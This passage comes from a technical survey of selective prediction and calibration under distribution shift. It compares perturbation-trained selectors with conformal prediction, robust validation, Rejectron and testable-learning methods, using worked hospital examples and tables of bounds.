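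The team tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen2.5-32B. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice exam questions, the approach had a calibration error of 4.2% to 4.6%, compared with 17% to 50% for two earlier trained methods. The training questions came from other collections, so the test involves some change of domain, though the training questions were also multiple-choice.

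Fisch and colleagues use perturbations only in training, but Khanmohammadi and colleagues also perturb every answer during use, to measure how stable it is. Their network then replaces the model's confidence estimate and rejects nothing, so it is closer to recalibration than to abstention.

Maheshwari and Raina rank questions for abstention, but they do not train a selector, set a threshold or treat their score as a calibrated probability. SIFT, the detector for unfaithful reasoning, comes closest to the full procedure, but its threshold limits the share of wrong verdicts rather than the calibration error. None of these methods trains a selector on altered prompts to keep a language model's confidence calibrated on the prompts the selector accepts.

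## Can anything be guaranteed on a domain nobody has seen?

Suppose a model reads scans at one hospital and gives some patients a 70% risk of falling ill, and 70% of them do. At a second hospital the scans look the same, but only 50% of the patients given a 70% risk fall ill, perhaps because the hospital offers a better preventive treatment. A selector that uses only the scans gives them the same scores as before and accepts the same share, so the accepted 70% predictions overstate the risk by 20 percentage points. No other rule based only on the scans could detect the change, because the scans are the same at both hospitals.

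With just 50 outcomes, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the drop about 90% of the time. But a hospital that has just adopted the model has no outcomes yet.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this limit in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Complete knowledge of the old domain, and of how common each input is in the new one, is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy there. Determining it also requires an assumption strong enough to establish how likely each label is for each input in the new domain.

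The same unlabelled data can fit two kinds of shift, and then the data alone cannot show which one occurred. Say half of the patients at the old hospital are ill, and a blood test is positive for 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. A positive result then means an 80% chance of illness. At the new hospital, 62% of patients test positive. If only the inputs have changed, a positive result still means an 80% chance. If illness has become more common and the test works as before, 70% of patients are ill and a positive result means a chance of about 90%.

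Methods without a guarantee can still be useful. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled validation examples below it equals the model's error rate on those examples. They then use the share of new inputs below that threshold as the estimated error rate in the new domain. Across many artificial and natural shifts, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. However, the method would show no change in error rate at the second hospital above.

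### Only the inputs change

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into intervals with a guarantee. In the simplest version, an engineer measures how far off a fixed model was on labelled examples, finds a margin that covers, say, 80% of those errors, and adds it on both sides of each new prediction. If the new examples come from the same source, at least 80% of the intervals contain the true value, however poor the model is.

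*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extends the guarantee to a new domain where inputs relate to outcomes in the same way as before. The engineer must know the density ratio, which is how much more common each input is in the new domain than in the old one, and weights each past error by that ratio.

For example, a model predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital. At the old hospital, two thirds of patients are younger and one third are older. At the new hospital, the proportions are reversed, so the density ratio is 0.5 for younger patients and 2 for older ones. The engineer has nine labelled patients, six younger ones with errors of 1 to 6 days and three older ones with errors of 8, 10 and 14 days. The calculation also includes the new patient, who is older, and treats the error as infinite because the outcome is unknown. Weighted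 by these ratios, the patients add up to 6 × 0.5 + 3 × 2 + 2 = 11.

| Errors up to | Share, unweighted | Share, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 60% | 27% |
| 8 days | 70% | 45% |
| 10 days | 80% | 64% |
| 14 days | 90% | 82% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% |

For an 80% guarantee, the unweighted margin is 10 days and the weighted margin is 14. For a 90% guarantee, the weighted margin would be unlimited, because three older patients are too few to support a finite one. A common rule of thumb for effective sample size divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. Here that gives 9²/13.5 = 6, so the nine weighted patients provide only about as much information as six equally weighted ones.

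Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, resampled to create a known shift. Ordinary intervals with a 90% target contained the true value 82.2% of the time. Weighting by the true ratio raised this to 90.8%.

In practice the ratio has to be estimated from unlabelled data, for example by training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If the classifier gives an input a 75% chance of being new, that input gets a weight of 0.75/0.25 = 3. On the wing data this gave 91.0%, but those inputs have only five features, and estimating the ratio for whole lung scans would be far harder. Estimating it is easy if the hospitals differ only in the mix of one recorded factor, such as sex, because the ratio then depends on that factor alone. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the same kind of weighting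 to label shift.

An interval that contains the truth 90% of the time is not a calibrated probability. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) uses the density ratio to provide one. It divides the inputs into bins and replaces the confidence in each bin with a weighted average of the old outcomes:

$$\hat\pi_b=\frac{\sum_{i\in b}w(x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_{i\in b}w(x_i)}.$$

In the earlier example of covariate shift, the patients with a stated risk of 30% were a mix of younger patients, whose true rate was 10%, and older ones, whose true rate was 50%. The older share rose from half at the old hospital to nine in ten at the new one. The weights are therefore 0.2 for younger patients and 1.8 for older ones, and the formula gives (0.2 × 0.1 + 1.8 × 0.5)/2 = 46%. This is the correct figure for the new hospital, and calculating it requires outcomes only from the old one.

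If the ratio is known and bounded, the corrected confidences are approximately calibrated, and the error shrinks as the labelled data grow. If the ratio is estimated, the guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite data, and only if the estimate converges to the true ratio. The paper also proves that no such guarantee can cover every distribution for temperature scaling, even without a shift. Temperature scaling never merges different confidences, so it would need the true rate at each one.

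The result for weighted bins holds for any fixed division of the inputs. An engineer could therefore fix a selector and its threshold, then make "accepted, with a confidence between 0.25 and 0.35" one of the bins. This would guarantee approximate selective calibration in the new domain if the ratio is right and only the distribution of inputs has changed.

### The new distribution stays within a stated distance

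In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) assume only a limit on the total change in the distribution, so they do not need to know which inputs become more common or whether the relation between input and label changes. One of their measures of this change is the average of (r − 1)² over the old distribution, where r is the ratio of new to old probability for each combination of input and label. In the hospital-stay example, this is ⅔ × 0.25 + ⅓ × 1 = 0.5.

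Their method gives each input a set of possible answers, such as a list of classes. Set coverage is the share of these sets that contain the true answer. If sets have a set coverage of β on the old distribution, then on any distribution within distance ρ it is at least

$$\beta-\sqrt{\rho\,\beta(1-\beta)}.$$

(The paper has an extra factor of 2 under the root, which applies to a definition of the distance that gives values half as large.) The engineer picks β so that this lower limit equals the target. The table shows the result for a target of 90%.

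| Distance ρ | Worst case for ordinary 90% sets | β needed to guarantee 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 87% | 92.6% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 96.1% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 98.5% |
| 1 | 60% | 99.2% |

This approach can allow for the hidden change described at the start of the section. Among patients with a stated risk of 70%, a drop in the true rate to 50% is a distance of 0.2²/(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.19. Sets built for that distance would still contain the true outcome often enough. But at that distance the true rate could be anything from 50% to 90%, so nobody could give these patients a single calibrated risk. A 90% set would have to list both "ill" and "healthy", so it would always contain the true outcome but give the doctor no information.

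The hard part is choosing ρ. Cauchois and colleagues estimate it from the labelled validation data:

1. On half of the data, fit a linear model to find the direction in which inputs tend to have larger errors.
2. On the other half, look at groups of neighbouring inputs along that direction that contain at least a chosen share of the data, such as a third.
3. Enlarge the sets until they reach the target in the worst of these groups, and work out the distance that this enlargement protects against.

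The idea is that future data may differ from present data about as much as parts of the present data differ from each other. Fisch and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they reweight the hospitals in a lung cancer trial.

The team tested the method on newly collected photographs that closely follow the original CIFAR-10 and ImageNet collections. Ordinary conformal sets had 88% coverage instead of 95% on the new CIFAR-10 photographs and 80% instead of 90% on the new ImageNet ones. The robust sets consistently had better coverage without being much larger. The theorem applies only if the real distance is no greater than ρ, and the team calls how to choose ρ the most glaring open question.

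### The labelling rule is fixed and unlabelled test inputs are available

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the inputs change in any way, even if an adversary picks them. But it assumes that a fixed rule from a known class determines every label, and that the learner sees a batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to reject.

A simple case shows why the learner needs to see the batch of test inputs. Suppose the rule says "yes" inside some interval on a line and "no" outside it, and every training example is a "no". The interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training examples. A learner that predicts "no" everywhere will be wrong on every test input if they all fall inside the interval. But a learner that can see the test inputs can reject those in any gap that contains more than, say, five of them, and predict "no" for the rest.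 Because the interval fits into a single gap, at most five of the accepted inputs can be wrong.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to other classes of rules:

1. Find a classifier h in the class that makes no mistakes on the training examples.
2. Search the class for a rival that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
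3. If the two disagree on more than a share ε of all the test inputs, reject every input on which they disagree and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h on whatever is left.

Each round removes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The true rule is a possible rival, since it fits all the training examples. When the search stops, the true rule therefore disagrees with h on at most a share ε of the test inputs, and those disagreements are exactly h's mistakes. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, so it will seldom reject new inputs of the same kind.

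The bound depends on the class's VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. With n labelled training examples and n unlabelled test inputs, let

$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(2n)}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, the system rejects at most a share ε* of ordinary inputs, and at most 2ε* of the inputs from the new domain are both accepted and wrong. A linear rule with nine features has d = 10. For δ = 5%, the limits are:

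| n | Ordinary inputs rejected | New inputs accepted and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29% | 57% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4% | 6.8% |

These limits are loose even for a small linear rule, and a neural network with thousands of weights would need far more data. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no learner can beat the general √(d/n) rate for every class, so halving the limit takes about four times as much data.

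The theorem bounds rejections among inputs like the training data because it cannot guarantee a low rejection rate in the new domain. There, the share of rejections is at most ε* plus the total variation distance between the training and new distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The error limit counts mistakes as a share of all new inputs, including those the system rejects. If the system rejects 90% of inputs and answers 5% incorrectly, half of its answers are wrong.

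Uncertain outcomes weaken the guarantee further. If even the best rule in the class has an error rate of η in both domains, no learner can guarantee that errors and rejections both stay below √(η/8). This bound is 5% when η is 2% and 19% when η is 30%, as it would be for a group of patients who each have a 30% chance of cancer. A separate result allows for randomly flipped labels, but it measures errors against the underlying rule, which predicts "no cancer" for all these patients. This theory is therefore of little use for the kind of patients selective calibration is meant for.

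In a small experiment, the team trained classifiers on eight handwritten lower-case letters. In the first test, half the inputs were capitals. In the second, half were thousands of near-copies of a few letters that the classifier had misread. SelectiveNet, a neural network with a built-in reject option, rejected mostly capitals and had an error rate of 0.8% in the first test, but it misread all the near-copies in the second. A simplified relative of Rejectron handled both tests by learning to tell test inputs from training inputs. It needs no labels to decide what to reject, so an engineer can pair it with a separately trained classifier, but it may reject some inputs unnecessarily.

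### Can a computer find the rivals?

Rejectron relies on finding the rule in the class with the fewest errors, which is computationally intractable even for some simple classes. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) avoids this by letting the learner reject a whole test set instead of single inputs. The learner must have a low error rate on any set it accepts, and it must accept if the test inputs come from the training distribution.

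One of their algorithms compares the averages of the features, their squares and their products between the test inputs and the training distribution. If a feature's average square is 1 in training and 1.4 in the test set, the algorithm rejects the set. If all the averages match closely, it fits a polynomial to the training labels and uses the polynomial's sign as the prediction. The algorithm is efficient for linear rules, decision trees and some other classes, provided that the training inputs follow a convenient distribution such as a Gaussian.

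But even a tiny shift can make this test reject everything. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gives versions that accept test sets with moderate shifts. It also gives the first algorithms for rejecting single inputs whose running time stays manageable as the number of features grows, again for convenient training distributions. The method searches for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the test inputs than it should be. Nearly all the inputs where that polynomial is very large must then be outliers, so the algorithm rejects them and repeats the search.

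*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, without assumptions about the training inputs, rejecting whole test sets is not much easier than judging single inputs. A learner that rejects a test set has in effect distinguished it from the training data. The paper's construction uses this ability to divide the inputs into regions until each one either passes the learner's test, contains almost only test inputs, or contains almost only training inputs. The system rejects the regions that contain almost only test inputs.

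Rejecting whole sets is therefore hard too. Even for linear rules, an efficient method would also solve a learning problem that researchers had not solved despite decades of work when the paper appeared in May 2026. The paper gets around this for linear rules by letting the learner, before it sees the test set, request labels for inputs it chooses. A hospital would need to have doctors label specially selected or constructed cases.

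*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the approach to sequences of decisions, such as driving. The system copies an expert whose actions it has seen in one environment. In the new environment, it has recordings of the situations the expert met but not of what the expert did. It follows one policy that fits the recorded actions and stops as soon as any of a small set of other policies that fit them equally well would act differently. For instance, a car trained on dry roads might pull over in a blizzard.

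The guarantee limits how often the system stops in the old environment and how much worse than the expert it performs before stopping in the new one. If Rejectron were applied separately at every step, the data required would grow with the square of the number of steps. The new method avoids this growth but still needs a lot of data. For a million candidate policies and 95% certainty, a million recorded runs from each environment give a bound of about 14% on the stopping rate.

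### How do simulated perturbations compare?

| Method | What may change | What it requires | What it promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal prediction | Inputs only | Density ratio | Intervals that contain the truth |
| Weighted bins | Inputs only | Density ratio | Calibrated confidence |
| Robust validation | Anything, within a limit | Maximum distance | Sets that contain the truth |
| Rejectron | Inputs only, without limit | Fixed rule from a known class, unlabelled test inputs | Few errors, few rejections of ordinary inputs |
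| Testable learning | Inputs only, without limit | The same, usually with a convenient training distribution | Few errors, or rejection of the whole test set |
| Selector trained on perturbations | Whatever the perturbations imitate | Perturbation family | Nothing proved about calibration |

Fisch and colleagues contrast their selector with corrections that need a density ratio or a maximum distance. Their selector needs neither, so it can learn from photographs and scans for which nobody could estimate a ratio reliably. But its calibration on a new domain has to be tested experimentally.

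A limited guarantee is possible for perturbations too. If a selector with a fixed threshold has a true calibration error of at most 0.06 under each perturbation in a list, its error is also at most 0.06 on any mixture of those perturbed data sets. At each confidence level, the observed rate in the mixture is an average of the separate rates. Opposite gaps may cancel, but the average gap cannot exceed the largest of the separate errors. Cauchois and colleagues reason in the same way about prediction sets for mixtures of subgroups. This bound gives some theoretical support for training on the worst perturbations rather than the average one.

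The argument fails if the engineer resets the threshold using unlabelled tuning data from the new domain, because the system then accepts different inputs from those used to calculate the 0.06. The argument also requires the new domain to be a mixture of the listed perturbations, so a list containing only rotations would not cover fog.
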